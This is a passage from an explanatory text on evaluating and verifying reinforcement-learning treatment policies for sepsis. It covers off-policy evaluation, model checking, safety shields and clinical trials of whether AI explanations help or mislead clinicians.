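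The 2018 results made the AI Clinician a reasonable candidate for further testing, but they did not establish that following its advice would save lives. The developers later carried out a hazard analysis and bedside studies.

### The vasopressin-timing study

In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) studied the narrower question of when doctors should add vasopressin for patients already on norepinephrine. They trained a policy on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals and tested it on 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals. The policy decided each hour, for up to 120 hours, whether to start the drug. It would have started vasopressin in 87% of the test patients, while doctors started it in 31%.

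The estimated reward was 31 higher under the policy than under the doctors (95% confidence interval 15 to 52). In the 628 test patients from the original hospitals, it was 15 higher (−48 to 129). These numbers are hard to interpret medically. According to The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a critical appraisal of the study, the reward was 1 point for each hour survived, minus 20 for death, with smaller bonuses for signs of improvement. Ignoring the bonuses, a patient who left intensive care after 24 hours would therefore score 24, the same as one who died there after 44 hours, while one who died after 100 hours would score 80.

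Kalimouttou and colleagues also used a common outcome, death in hospital. The odds of death were 19% lower when doctors' decisions agreed with the policy (odds ratio 0.81, interval 0.73 to 0.91). This is better evidence than the reward, but three problems remain.

Few patients received vasopressin when the policy recommended it. Among 2,362 patients for whom the policy recommended the drug and doctors gave it at some point, only 338 (14%) received it in the recommended hour. Most of the other patients for whom the policy recommended vasopressin never received it. The Bottom Line adds that the training method did not penalize actions that doctors had never taken in a given state, and that the evaluation gives too little weight to difficult cases, where the policy and the doctors are most likely to disagree.

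The result also depended on design choices. It lost statistical significance when the researchers used two-hour steps or gave the parts of the reward equal weight. Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95 moved the odds ratio to 0.91, with an interval that included 1.

A fairly weak unmeasured factor could explain the association. Because death was common, the risk ratio is roughly $\sqrt{1/0.81}$, or 1.11, which gives the study's E-value of 1.46. The same calculation for the upper end of the interval, 0.91, gives only 1.27. In the earlier example, patients who looked worse were four times as likely to get the high dose and more than three times as likely to die. The OVISS data did not include the source of the infection or how quickly doctors controlled it, and either could matter this much.

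Kalimouttou and colleagues ran two tests in which they expected no effect. The odds ratios were 1.17 and 1.10, and neither was significant, but both confidence intervals were wide enough to include a bias as large as the reported benefit. They call for randomised trials before bedside use.

### Keeping the policy within reach of the data

A developer can avoid some of these problems by choosing rewards and policies that the records are able to evaluate. Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez (2019), in *Defining Admissible Rewards for High-Confidence Policy Evaluation*, call a reward admissible if the policy trained on it passes two tests. For a reward that is a weighted sum of features, let $w$ be the weights and $\mu$ the expected discounted totals of the features under the policy, so that its value is $w^\top\mu$. With $\mu_b$ for the doctors, the first test is

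$$\frac{w^\top\mu_b}{1+\varepsilon} \le w^\top\mu \le \frac{w^\top\mu_b}{1-\varepsilon}$$

If the doctors' value is 60 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, the policy's value must be between 50 and 75. A much higher value fails too, because it more likely means that the reward omits something important than that the policy is brilliant. The second test compares the estimated value with a lower confidence bound:

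$$V_{\text{lb}} \ge (1-\Delta)\,w^\top\hat\mu$$

If the estimate is 60 and $\Delta$ is 0.25, the lower bound must be at least 45. If the developer's proposed reward fails either test, an algorithm searches for the closest weights to the proposed ones that pass both.

An admissible reward is safer to work with but can still be wrong. A reward that leads the policy to copy the doctors, including their mistakes, would pass easily. Prasad and colleagues recommend a looser first test when the doctors in the records may be badly biased.

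Cross off-policy evaluation checks whether a policy's advantage depends on one weighting of the reward. Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, applied it to ventilator settings for COVID-19 patients. They trained models with six weightings of final outcomes against short-term goals, such as better oxygen levels, and evaluated each policy on the five weightings it had not trained on. Of 138,240 policies, 17,182 did well on their own weighting, but only 9,635 of these (56%) also passed on the others.

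This test exposes policies tuned to one set of weights, but it could miss a flawed component because all six rewards share the same components. Some policies could also look good by chance, since the test set had only about 335 admissions for 138,240 policies. If each policy had a 5% chance of this, nearly 7,000 would look good on average. The researchers also found a model that passed every numerical test but was biased against one combination of air pressure and oxygen, a bias they thought could rule out clinical use.

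They also limited each recommendation to one step up or down from the current setting. Deferring to doctors is another restriction, and it preserves especially large amounts of data. Where a policy defers, $\pi$ equals $\pi_b$ and the ratio is 1. If the policy in the ten-step example deferred at eight steps, 36% of the records would match at the other two, leaving 3,600 patients instead of 60.

The PROP-RL pipeline uses this idea. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, applied it to daily decisions about loop diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid through the kidneys. The data were 36,570 stays at one Michigan hospital. The pipeline has five steps:

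1. Divide the development data, from 2015 to 2018, into training and validation sets in ten different ways.
2. Group patients' conditions into a small number of states, and try several groupings.
3. Estimate how often doctors give the drug in each state.
4. Train policies that avoid rare actions, choose settings that do well across the ten divisions, and defer to doctors wherever the decision makes little difference to the outcome.
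5. Test the final policy on 6,805 stays from 2019.

The final policy deferred in 36 of 60 states, recommended the doctors' most common choice in 22, and contradicted it in two. Its effective sample size was 3,168. Estimated mortality fell from 6.2% to 5.7%, a difference of 0.52 percentage points with an interval from −0.03 to 1.05. Without the deferral step, every policy had an effective sample size below 10% of the validation set.

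The estimate matters most in the two states where the policy's choice differed from doctors' choices. Among the 2,152 stays that included them, estimated mortality fell from 3.8% to 2.2% under the policy, with an effective sample size of 550. These patients were slightly older and had mild kidney impairment, and doctors gave them the drug about a third of the time. Doctors may have chosen the patients they thought could tolerate it, for reasons missing from the record. PROP-RL makes the estimate far more precise, but it cannot remove this kind of bias. Lee and colleagues regard the result as a preliminary step before prospective studies.

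### What an assessor should demand

With the policy, the outcome and the pass marks fixed in advance, as for tests of the reward, an assessor can ask for the following results:

| What to report | Result that should stop the project |
|---|---|
| Estimated mortality for the doctors' own policy, next to their actual mortality | The two clearly differ |
| Effective sample size, number of deaths and largest single weight | A handful of patients determine the estimate |
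| Results from importance sampling, fitted Q evaluation and a doubly robust method, on a common clinical outcome | The methods disagree on whether the policy beats the doctors |
| Results for a random policy and a policy that gives no drugs | Either does as well as the trained policy |
| Results under different assumptions about doses that doctors never gave | The policy beats the doctors only under a favourable assumption |
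| Results with other time steps, random seeds and reasonable reward weights | The advantage disappears |
| Strength of the missing factor that could explain the result | Clinicians can name a plausible factor that strong |
| Results for the sickest patients and other important groups | The policy appears to harm one of them |

The first check is to compare estimated with actual outcomes under the doctors' own policy, which is simple but easy to omit. In PROP-RL, estimated and actual mortality under that policy were both 6.2%. The Bottom Line criticises OVISS for not reporting how accurate its model of the doctors' decisions was.

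Rhee, like Lee and colleagues, uses a minimum effective sample size of 10%, which can still be too small. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) reserved 500 patients for its final test, and 10% of that is 50. At 15% mortality, the estimate would depend on seven or eight deaths. An assessor should therefore also set a minimum number of effective deaths.

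The next step after a failure depends on the cause. If too few records match the policy, the developer can make it defer more often and test it again on new patients. If the advantage disappears with different reward weights, clinicians need to settle the weights before anyone trains another policy. If an important factor is missing from the records, the developer has to start recording it or test the treatment in a randomised trial, because more records of the same kind will not help.

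## Proving properties of the trained policy

Estimates from past records can leave a policy's effect on mortality uncertain, even with data from thousands of patient stays. Probabilistic model checking computes exact probabilities, but for a mathematical model of the patients, so how well the results apply to real patients depends on the model's accuracy.

### A model with four states

The developer first lists the possible states, the actions available in each state and the probability of each next state. Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, gives a small example. With descriptive names added, it looks like this:

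| State | Treatment | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| On admission | A | 70% still ill, 30% survive |
| On admission | B | 40% still ill, 60% die |
| Still ill | A | 80% survive, 20% die |

Next, the developer writes a property in a formal language. For example,

$$P_{\max}(\Diamond\,\text{survived})$$

stands for the highest probability, over all possible policies, that the patient eventually survives. A program called a model checker then works backwards from the outcomes. A patient who is still ill has a 0.8 chance of survival, so treatment A on admission gives 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86. Treatment B gives 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. These are the best and worst survival probabilities that any policy can have in this model.

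Properties can also describe the order of events. For example, the probability of surviving without ever being in the "still ill" state is 0.3 with treatment A and 0 with treatment B. Similarly, a developer could ask how often a dosing policy reaches the maximum vasopressor dose before trying more fluid.

Once the developer fixes a policy, each state has only one action, and the model checker returns a single probability instead of a range. COOL-MC, the tool Gross used, starts from the first state, looks up the policy's action, adds the states this action can lead to, and does the same for each new state. This can make checking possible when a model with every action in every state would be too large.

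### Checking a sepsis policy

In February 2026, Gross applied COOL-MC to the ICU-Sepsis benchmark, a model that Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024) built from the records of about 17,000 MIMIC-III patients. They grouped similar conditions into 716 states, including survival and death, and estimated the probability of moving from one state to another by counting. For example, if doctors gave a dose 50 times in one state and the patient then moved to a particular other state 10 times, the estimated probability of that move is 0.2.

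Gross computed what the best and worst policies could achieve in this model, where a high SOFA score means one in the top quarter:

| Event | Lowest probability | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | 0.633 | 0.8751 |
| Survival without ever having a high SOFA score | 0.2986 | 0.4667 |
| High SOFA score and high lactate together | 0.2047 | 0.4145 |

The lower bound on survival comes from a policy that in effect chooses among doses doctors often used, because the model gives rare doses the average effect of common ones. It therefore doesn't show how harmful treatment could be. Gross also reports that at least 44% of patients reach a high SOFA score under any policy, but this figure includes patients who started with one.

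Gross then trained a neural network to recommend doses. The network first learned to copy an optimal policy that the model checker had found. It then trained on 25,000 simulated stays, during which a separate program replaced any suboptimal dose with a randomly chosen optimal one. The final policy's survival probability was 0.8751, equal to the upper bound.

The setup largely guaranteed this result, because the network was given the answers from the start. Choudhary and colleagues trained five standard algorithms without the answers, and after hundreds of thousands of simulated stays, the resulting policies had survival probabilities ranging from 0.79 to 0.86.

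Gross's study set the reward by hand, as 1 point for a patient who lives and 0 for one who dies, so it checked a policy and did not test a learned reward. A developer could extend the method to test one. In a model this small, a computer can find the best policy for a learned reward exactly, so if that policy does badly, poor training cannot be the cause. If its survival probability were 0.80, pursuing the learned reward would lower survival in the model by 7.5 percentage points. Clinicians could then decide whether anything else included in the reward justifies that loss.

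### What the survival figure hid

Gross used two methods to find which of the 47 inputs, such as age, blood pressure and recent doses, the policy relied on. Feature pruning cuts the network's connections from one input and recomputes the survival probability. Permutation importance shuffles one input's values across the states and measures how much the policy's choices change.

Pruning the input for the fluid dose from the previous four hours reduced survival the most. In the permutation test, the same input was the most important in 93.4% of states. Gross concludes that the policy may continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition.

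The survival probability could not reveal this because it depends only on which dose the policy picks in each state, not on which features of the state determine that choice. Suppose a model has two states. In one, the patient has low blood pressure and has just received a lot of fluid. In the other, the patient has normal pressure and has received none. A policy that gives fluid for low pressure and a policy that repeats the last dose make the same choices in both states, so they have the same survival probability. But if a new patient arrives with low pressure and has had no fluid, the policy that repeats the last dose gives nothing.

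The evidence also allows a less worrying interpretation. The network learned to copy a fixed list of doses, so it may use the previous fluid dose mainly to tell the states apart. Other inputs can still matter a great deal when one ranks first, and shuffling creates combinations of measurements that no real patient has. A more direct test would compare the policy's recommendations for pairs of realistic patients with the same previous dose but very different blood pressures.

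Model checking can also show how often patients receive a treatment. The policy recommends the maximum dose of both fluid and vasopressor in only 2.8% of states, but about 10% of patients reach one of those states. Counting only states would therefore underestimate how often patients receive such aggressive treatment.

### Shields

A shield checks each recommended action and replaces any that breaks a safety rule. Choudhary and colleagues note that abrupt changes in vasopressor dose can cause high blood pressure or an irregular heartbeat, so a hazard analysis might limit increases to one dose level per four-hour window. If a policy trained on a faulty reward then recommended a jump from level 0 to level 4, the shield would change it to level 1.

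This guarantee holds however bad the reward is. It does not need an accurate model of the patient, because the shield only compares the new dose with the last one. But it covers only the written rule. The policy can still reach level 4 in the fourth window, and if the reward is higher for too little vasopressor, the policy can leave the dose at 0 throughout. The rule could also delay treatment for a patient whose blood pressure suddenly collapses, so doctors must be able to override it.

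Rules about outcomes are harder to enforce. No treatment for septic shock can exclude death, so a rule can only limit the probability of death, and the shield needs a patient model to calculate that probability. One common design blocks any action that is riskier than the safest available one by more than a set margin. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) points out that this design does not limit the total risk. If the safest actions carry no risk and the margin is one percentage point per window, the total risk can still reach 16.5% over 18 windows.

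Heck and colleagues also proved that, in general, no shield can enforce a limit on total risk without sometimes interfering with a policy that already respects it. Suppose half of all patients have condition X and half have condition Y, and a drug seriously harms 10% of those who receive it. The rule allows serious harm in at most 5% of all patients. A policy that gives the drug for only one condition meets the rule, but one that gives it for both does not. When a patient with X arrives, the shield has no information about what the policy would do for Y. If the shield allows the drug for both conditions, the policy can break the rule. If it blocks the drug for either condition, it interferes with an acceptable policy that gives the drug only for that condition. Someone therefore has to make the medical decision about which patients may receive the riskier treatment.

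Explanations can help developers find where a policy needs a shield. In *xSRL*, Shefin, Rahman and colleagues trained one network to estimate an action's future reward and another to estimate its risk of breaking a safety rule. In simulations, they used these estimates to find dangerous states and added a shield without retraining the policy. The risk estimates had errors of up to about a third, so a state that looks safe may still be dangerous.

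### What the guarantees leave out

The probabilities in a clinical model come from a limited number of records. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, take this into account by putting an interval around each probability and building the shield for the worst case. If $N$ is the number of records and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the true value is outside the interval, the margin on each side is

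$$\eta = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

ICU-Sepsis accepts a dose in a given state if doctors used it there at least 20 times. With 20 records and $\delta$ = 0.05, the margin is 0.30. Suppose the 80% survival rate for patients who are still ill in the four-state example came from 20 records. The true rate could then be anywhere from 50% to 100%, and the best policy's survival probability anywhere from 0.65 to 1.

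The full sepsis model has 112,821 transitions. Being 95% confident that all their probabilities lie within their intervals requires a $\delta$ so small that the margin for 20 records grows to 0.62, which makes the intervals almost useless. Reducing the margin to 0.05 would take about 3,000 records for each dose in each state. Other statistical methods give narrower intervals, but none of them corrects for confounding, which can shift the whole interval away from the true probability.

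The upper bound of 0.8751 is probably also too high for real patients, because the optimal policy favours doses whose estimated results are high by chance. Simulated stays under the doctors' policy are also shorter, averaging 9.2 steps compared with 13.3 in the records.

Gross's analysis grouped patients and gave the network the average measurements of each group, so the result covers a few hundred average patients. A real patient in the same group has different measurements, so the network may recommend a different dose.

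COOL-MC also requires policies without memory, which choose a dose from the current state alone. Even the rule about raising the vasopressor by one level at a time depends on the previous dose. A developer can add that dose to the state, but with five possible levels this turns 716 states into as many as 3,580, and including three previous doses could require 89,500. Each state would then have far fewer records. *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2020) instead trained a network to summarise the patient's history, but the summary consists of continuous numbers, which do not fit into a short list of states.

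Finally, model checking requires a goal that can be written as a formula, such as "survive without a high SOFA score." "Receive the care this patient would have wanted" cannot be written this way. Using the learned reward as the formula would not help, because a policy can earn a high reward even if the reward function is wrong. A developer can still prove that the policy meets the parts of the goal that are easy to state, such as dose limits, but has to test the rest in other ways.

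### Proofs about neural networks

Neural network verification can cover patients whose measurements fall between the group averages. It tries to prove that a property holds for every input in a given range, for example that the policy recommends some vasopressor for every patient with a mean blood pressure below 50 and other measurements within stated limits. Unlike model checking, it does not predict what happens to the patient afterwards.

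Most tools work through the network layer by layer to calculate bounds on its output. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) shows why simple bounds can be too wide. Suppose two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$, and the next adds the two results. The output is $2x_1$, which lies between −2 and 2. But a method that treats the two intermediate results as independent only finds that the output lies between −4 and 4, so it cannot prove that the output stays below 3. Better methods track such dependencies or split the problem into smaller cases. The number of cases can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

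These tools now work well on many small and medium-sized networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best tool solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems in the main track, either proving the property or finding a counterexample. The largest network was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but the vision transformer benchmark used networks with only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters because transformers are harder to verify. Gross's sepsis network has roughly 0.8 million parameters and a simple structure, so current tools could probably prove some properties of it, at least for narrow ranges of measurements.

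The tools can be wrong. Eight of the 13 competitors gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a required counterexample, so an assessor should check important proofs with a second, independent tool. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second and had no recorded errors.

Network verification can also test a learned reward directly. For example, a developer could try to prove that a neural sepsis reward never rises when lactate rises and all other measurements stay the same. Several problems in the competition involve similar properties. If the verifier finds a counterexample, clinicians can check whether such a patient could exist and correct the reward before anyone trains a policy on it.

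The number of possible inputs is a major obstacle to proving properties of a medical chatbot. With a vocabulary of 50,257 word pieces, as in the 2019 language model GPT-2, there are about $10^{47}$ possible inputs of just ten pieces. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that a proof about all inputs is feasible only if the set of inputs has a structure that software can analyse without listing every input.

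Proofs about language models cover very little so far. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tested whether GPT-2 predicts the same next word piece after tiny numerical changes to its input. It certified that the prediction stays the same for 54% of 50 samples, or 40% with a stricter safety margin that eliminated the false certificates found in testing. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) verified only how a model of GPT-2's size closes quotation marks, and only for a specially constructed component, not the original model's own mechanism. Neither result comes close to proving that a chatbot will always tell a patient with signs of sepsis to go to hospital.

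A more practical option is to verify a small filter that screens questions before they reach the chatbot. One benchmark in the competition includes such a filter, a network with 128 hidden units that classifies medical queries. A language model turns each query and several rephrasings into lists of numbers, and the verification tool tries to prove that the filter gives the correct answer for every point in the smallest box that contains them. The proof does not cover the language model, so a question worded in an unexpected way may fall outside the box.

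## Testing whether explanations help clinicians

Proofs and shields stop only the errors that somebody wrote a rule against, so clinicians have to catch the rest. Developers often put an explanation beside each recommendation to help them. Researchers test whether this works by showing clinicians sound and faulty recommendations, adding explanations to some of each, and comparing how often clinicians accept each kind with and without an explanation. Useful explanations lead clinicians to accept more sound recommendations and fewer faulty ones. Researchers call the acceptance of faulty recommendations overreliance.

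Overall accuracy cannot replace these two counts, because it can rise even when explanations do nothing to help doctors tell right recommendations from wrong ones. Suppose 80 of every 100 recommendations are right, and explanations make doctors 5 percentage points more likely to accept any recommendation, right or wrong. The doctors then accept four more right recommendations and one more wrong one. If rejecting a right recommendation always leads to a wrong decision, and rejecting a wrong one always leads to a right decision, accuracy rises by three percentage points.

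### Experiments with sepsis doses

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), 86 intensive-care doctors prescribed fluid and vasopressor for patients described on a computer screen. Each doctor worked through 16 cases, the first four for practice. In the other 12, the screen showed the patient's data either alone or with one of three additions: the doses other doctors had given similar patients, the AI Clinician's dose, or the AI Clinician's dose with an explanation. What was shown for each patient varied between doctors, so the researchers could measure how much each addition changed the prescriptions.

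The AI Clinician's advice moved fluid doses by an average of 90 ml per hour without an explanation and 85 ml per hour with one. It moved vasopressor doses by 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute with or without an explanation. Doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations at about 2 out of 5, and their ratings did not predict how closely they followed the explained advice.

These explanations were weak, though. They listed the five measurements on which the patient was closest to the average for their state, one of the 750 for which the AI Clinician recommends a dose. The list would have been the same if the system had recommended a different dose for that state, so it could not have revealed a bad dose. The experiment also included no deliberately faulty doses. It measured how much the advice influenced doctors, which is little evidence of whether they were right to follow it.

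*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* tested faulty advice. In a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor and an experimenter playing the nurse, 38 doctors each treated six sepsis patients. For each patient, they chose doses, saw a recommendation with four explanations, and chose again. The researchers invented all six recommendations, and two were dangerous, such as a large increase in vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was already high. Doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe doses if a machine were about to give them automatically. The 92% figure in the study's abstract also counts doctors who asked for a senior opinion.

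They would also have stopped 29% of the safe doses. If a real system gave 1,000 recommendations and 100 were unsafe, doctors who behaved this way would stop 83 unsafe doses and 261 safe ones, and 17 unsafe doses would get through. When the nurse, following a script, argued for an unsafe dose, two junior doctors who had stopped it changed their minds.

In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) counted fixations, the moments when the eye rests on one spot, for the 19 of the 38 doctors whose eye-tracking glasses worked. The screen with the advice averaged 962 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. Nearly all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. The explanations averaged 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, but the study was too small to tell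 whether that difference was real.

The simulation does not rule out that explanations can help doctors reject dangerous doses, because every doctor saw explanations and there was no comparison group without them. The explanations were also identical for the safe and unsafe versions of each case, so the study could not test whether a real system's explanation would look odd beside a dangerous dose.

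### A biased diagnostic model

In the largest of these trials, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' respiratory failure. Each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. A random half of the clinicians also saw explanations of the predictions.

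| Predictions shown | Change in accuracy, no explanations | Change in accuracy, with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The baseline accuracy was 73.0%. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes the explanations as heatmaps of the chest X-ray. One biased model predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or older, and its heatmaps highlighted irrelevant signs such as low bone density. Even so, the heatmaps did not help clinicians recognise that the models were biased.

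With the biased models, explanations improved accuracy by 2.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. They may have recovered more than half of the lost accuracy or reduced accuracy slightly further. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites the 9.1-point fall in accuracy with explanations as part of an argument for verification over explanation. But accuracy fell further without explanations, so the trial gives no reason to think that the heatmaps caused the fall.

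### Trials in which explanations helped

The clearest success is a 2024 experiment by Senoner and colleagues, which Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026) describe in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*. Radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when they saw heatmaps alongside the model's predictions than when they saw the predictions alone. They were also more likely to follow correct predictions and to overrule wrong ones.

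Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, found a larger gain. They gave 101 radiologists 20 cases and randomly assigned each radiologist to one of four groups. A control group worked alone, and the other three each saw a different kind of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis. Accuracy with step-by-step reasoning was 12.2 points higher than in the control group and 7.2 points higher than with the plain diagnosis (interval 0.3 to 14.2).

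With step-by-step reasoning, radiologists followed more of the correct advice but were no better at rejecting wrong advice. They followed 91% to 94% of correct diagnoses, compared with 81% to 90% for the plain output, and 30.4% of wrong diagnoses, compared with 25.0% to 30.6%. These results only partly support Spitzer and colleagues' view that the gain came from radiologists judging the advice better. GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases against 75%). When the researchers kept only the cases in which its correctness was the same in every format, the benefit was no longer significant, although this also removed cases in which the advice could make the most difference.

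The list of five diagnoses did worst. Radiologists followed its first suggestion in 63% to 80% of cases where that suggestion was wrong. Doctors use such lists themselves, so a familiar format can still encourage overreliance.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 points in two comparisons, but participants overrode 37.7% of wrong advice when it came with explanations, compared with 40.0% when it did not.

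In He, Ying and colleagues (2026), *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, junior clinicians chose insulin doses more accurately when they used an AI system with explanations, while senior clinicians' accuracy hardly changed. To make the explanations acceptable to doctors, the researchers built medical knowledge into the method that generates them. But if the dosing model had learned something medically absurd, this built-in knowledge could replace the absurd reason with a sensible one, and the doctor would lose a warning about the model's error.

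### Why persuasive explanations can be dangerous

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied an assistant that cites sources for its answers to dermatology questions. Forty-six physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly on their own and 82.6% after seeing the assistant's answer and sources, when they corrected 110 errors but abandoned 23 right answers.

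The study used two measures that any hospital could adopt. The first covers cases where the doctor was wrong and the AI was right, and gives the share in which the doctor switched. The second covers cases where the doctor was right and the AI was wrong, and gives the share in which the doctor held firm. Both should be close to 100%:

| Physician's view of the citations | Switched to right advice | Resisted wrong advice |
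|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supports the answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The researchers did not randomise the citations, and a doctor who already finds an answer convincing may rate its citations more favourably. Even so, doctors gave up a correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where a wrong one seemed well supported.

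One possible reason is that people read the explanation instead of checking the case. In an eye-tracking study of hospital rostering, *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), explanations drew attention away from the shift plan users were supposed to check. Users liked the explanations, but acceptance did not change significantly. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* suggests that an explanation can also fix a person's view of the problem early, so they look mainly for evidence that fits it. Asking people for their own judgment before they see the advice can reduce overreliance. Participants in both the study by Chanda and colleagues and the simulated-ward study made a decision first, so doctors might follow more bad advice from software that shows its recommendation immediately.

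Average results also hide differences between clinicians. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) had ten clinicians estimate the age of a fetus from 65 ultrasound images, first alone, then with a model's estimates, and then with explanations as well. The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 and then to 14.3, but the second drop could easily be due to chance. When explanations were added, one clinician's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98% of images, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Nothing the researchers recorded beforehand, including experience, predicted who would benefit.

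Reviews of the field are also mixed. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* includes a study in which explanations improved a combined measure of how often clinicians accepted correct advice and rejected wrong advice. In *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, the factors with the most consistent effects were whether the AI was right and what clinicians thought of AI beforehand.

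### What the trials explained

| Study | Source of the advice | What the explanations described |
|---|---|---|
| Nagendran and colleagues, prescribing | AI Clinician | Part of a policy: how it classified the patient |
| Nagendran and colleagues, simulated ward | Invented doses | An imaginary policy, including its expected reward |
| Jabbour and colleagues | Standard and deliberately biased models | A prediction of the diagnosis |
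| Nicolson and colleagues | Ultrasound model | A prediction of fetal age |
| Spitzer and colleagues | GPT-4 | A predicted diagnosis |
| Chanda and colleagues | Citation-based assistant | Evidence for an answer |

None of these studies tested an explanation of a learned reward. The closest was one of the four explanations in the simulated ward, which described in words how much higher the expected total reward was for the recommended dose than for the alternatives, but not what the reward consisted of.

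### The dispute over explanations

An explanation that helps one group may be useless to another. Developers use explanations to look for faults. They have days to follow up a clue and lose little if it leads nowhere. A clinician has minutes to decide about one patient and bears the legal consequences. *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) therefore recommends designing explanations as one source among the many that doctors consult. Patients need to understand a decision well enough to question it. Regulators need a record they can check against the developer's claims, so a brief, simple explanation on a screen is of little use to them.

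Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, made the best-known case against explaining opaque models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argues that if an explanation matched everything the model computes, it would be equal to the model, so nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and the user cannot tell where. She adds that heatmaps do "not explain anything except where the network is looking", and recommends using readable models instead.

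One reply is that an explanation can be incomplete without being false. For example, "The recommendation would change if lactate were normal" can be exactly true of a network with a million parameters. Readable models can also mislead, as when correlated measurements gave weights in a linear reward the wrong signs, and they may be less accurate on images or free text. The case for readable models is strongest where they perform as well as opaque ones, as Chang and colleagues' additive sepsis reward did.

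By contrast, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021) that current explanations cannot justify a decision about an individual patient, because knowing how a model reached an answer does not make the answer right. They would rely on rigorous validation instead. The results for the biased models in Jabbour's trial support their argument. Clinicians who saw heatmaps still became less accurate, whereas a test on patients over 80 without pneumonia would have exposed the age-biased model before anyone used it.

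But validation finds a fault only if someone tests the model on the patients it gets wrong, and explanations can suggest which patients to test. A developer who sees heatmaps highlighting bone density has a reason to compare results across age groups. Average accuracy also doesn't help a doctor judge a particular case. Explanations may not solve either problem reliably, though. Hatherley and colleagues cite work in which explanation methods failed to detect a model's dependence on spurious correlations.

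Hatherley and colleagues defend explanations that only approximate the model. Doctors trust colleagues whose stated reasons may not match how they reached a judgment, so it seems unfair to demand more of software. An approximate explanation can still help a doctor predict how the output would change with different inputs. It can also help the doctor justify a decision to the patient, especially when combined with information about the system's reliability, training data and known weaknesses. The comparison has limits, because a doctor can question a colleague and learn over years when to trust them.

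Respect for patients is another reason to give explanations, even when they don't improve accuracy. A patient who receives a risky treatment on a machine's advice has a claim to know why, and can object only to reasons they know about. Explanations can also help people without medical training. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, some readers of radiology reports corrected a wrong judgment after seeing the explanation for an AI prediction that was itself wrong. But in the dermatology experiments described in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), explanations increased automation bias among lay participants, while experienced physicians were more resistant.

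The critics' best reply is that an explanation can give a false reason. Suppose a hospital tells a patient that the system advised against a treatment because of her kidney function. A new test shows that her kidneys are healthy, but the advice stays the same because the model had really relied on her age. Contesting the reason she was given could never have changed the decision. An explanation meant to help patients contest decisions therefore has to pass a faithfulness test first, even if patients find it reassuring.

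### When the thing to explain is an objective

Most of this dispute assumes that the system makes predictions that can later be checked. A reward also defines what counts as a good result, and no later observation can settle whether survival on dialysis deserves 9 points or 1. Testing alone is therefore not enough, because validation requires a measure of success, and the choice of measure is part of what people disagree about.

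Consider an invented choice between two doses under a reward like that of Raghu and colleagues, with +15 for survival, −15 for death and extra points for falling lactate. Ignoring the other terms and discounting, the system's predictions might be:
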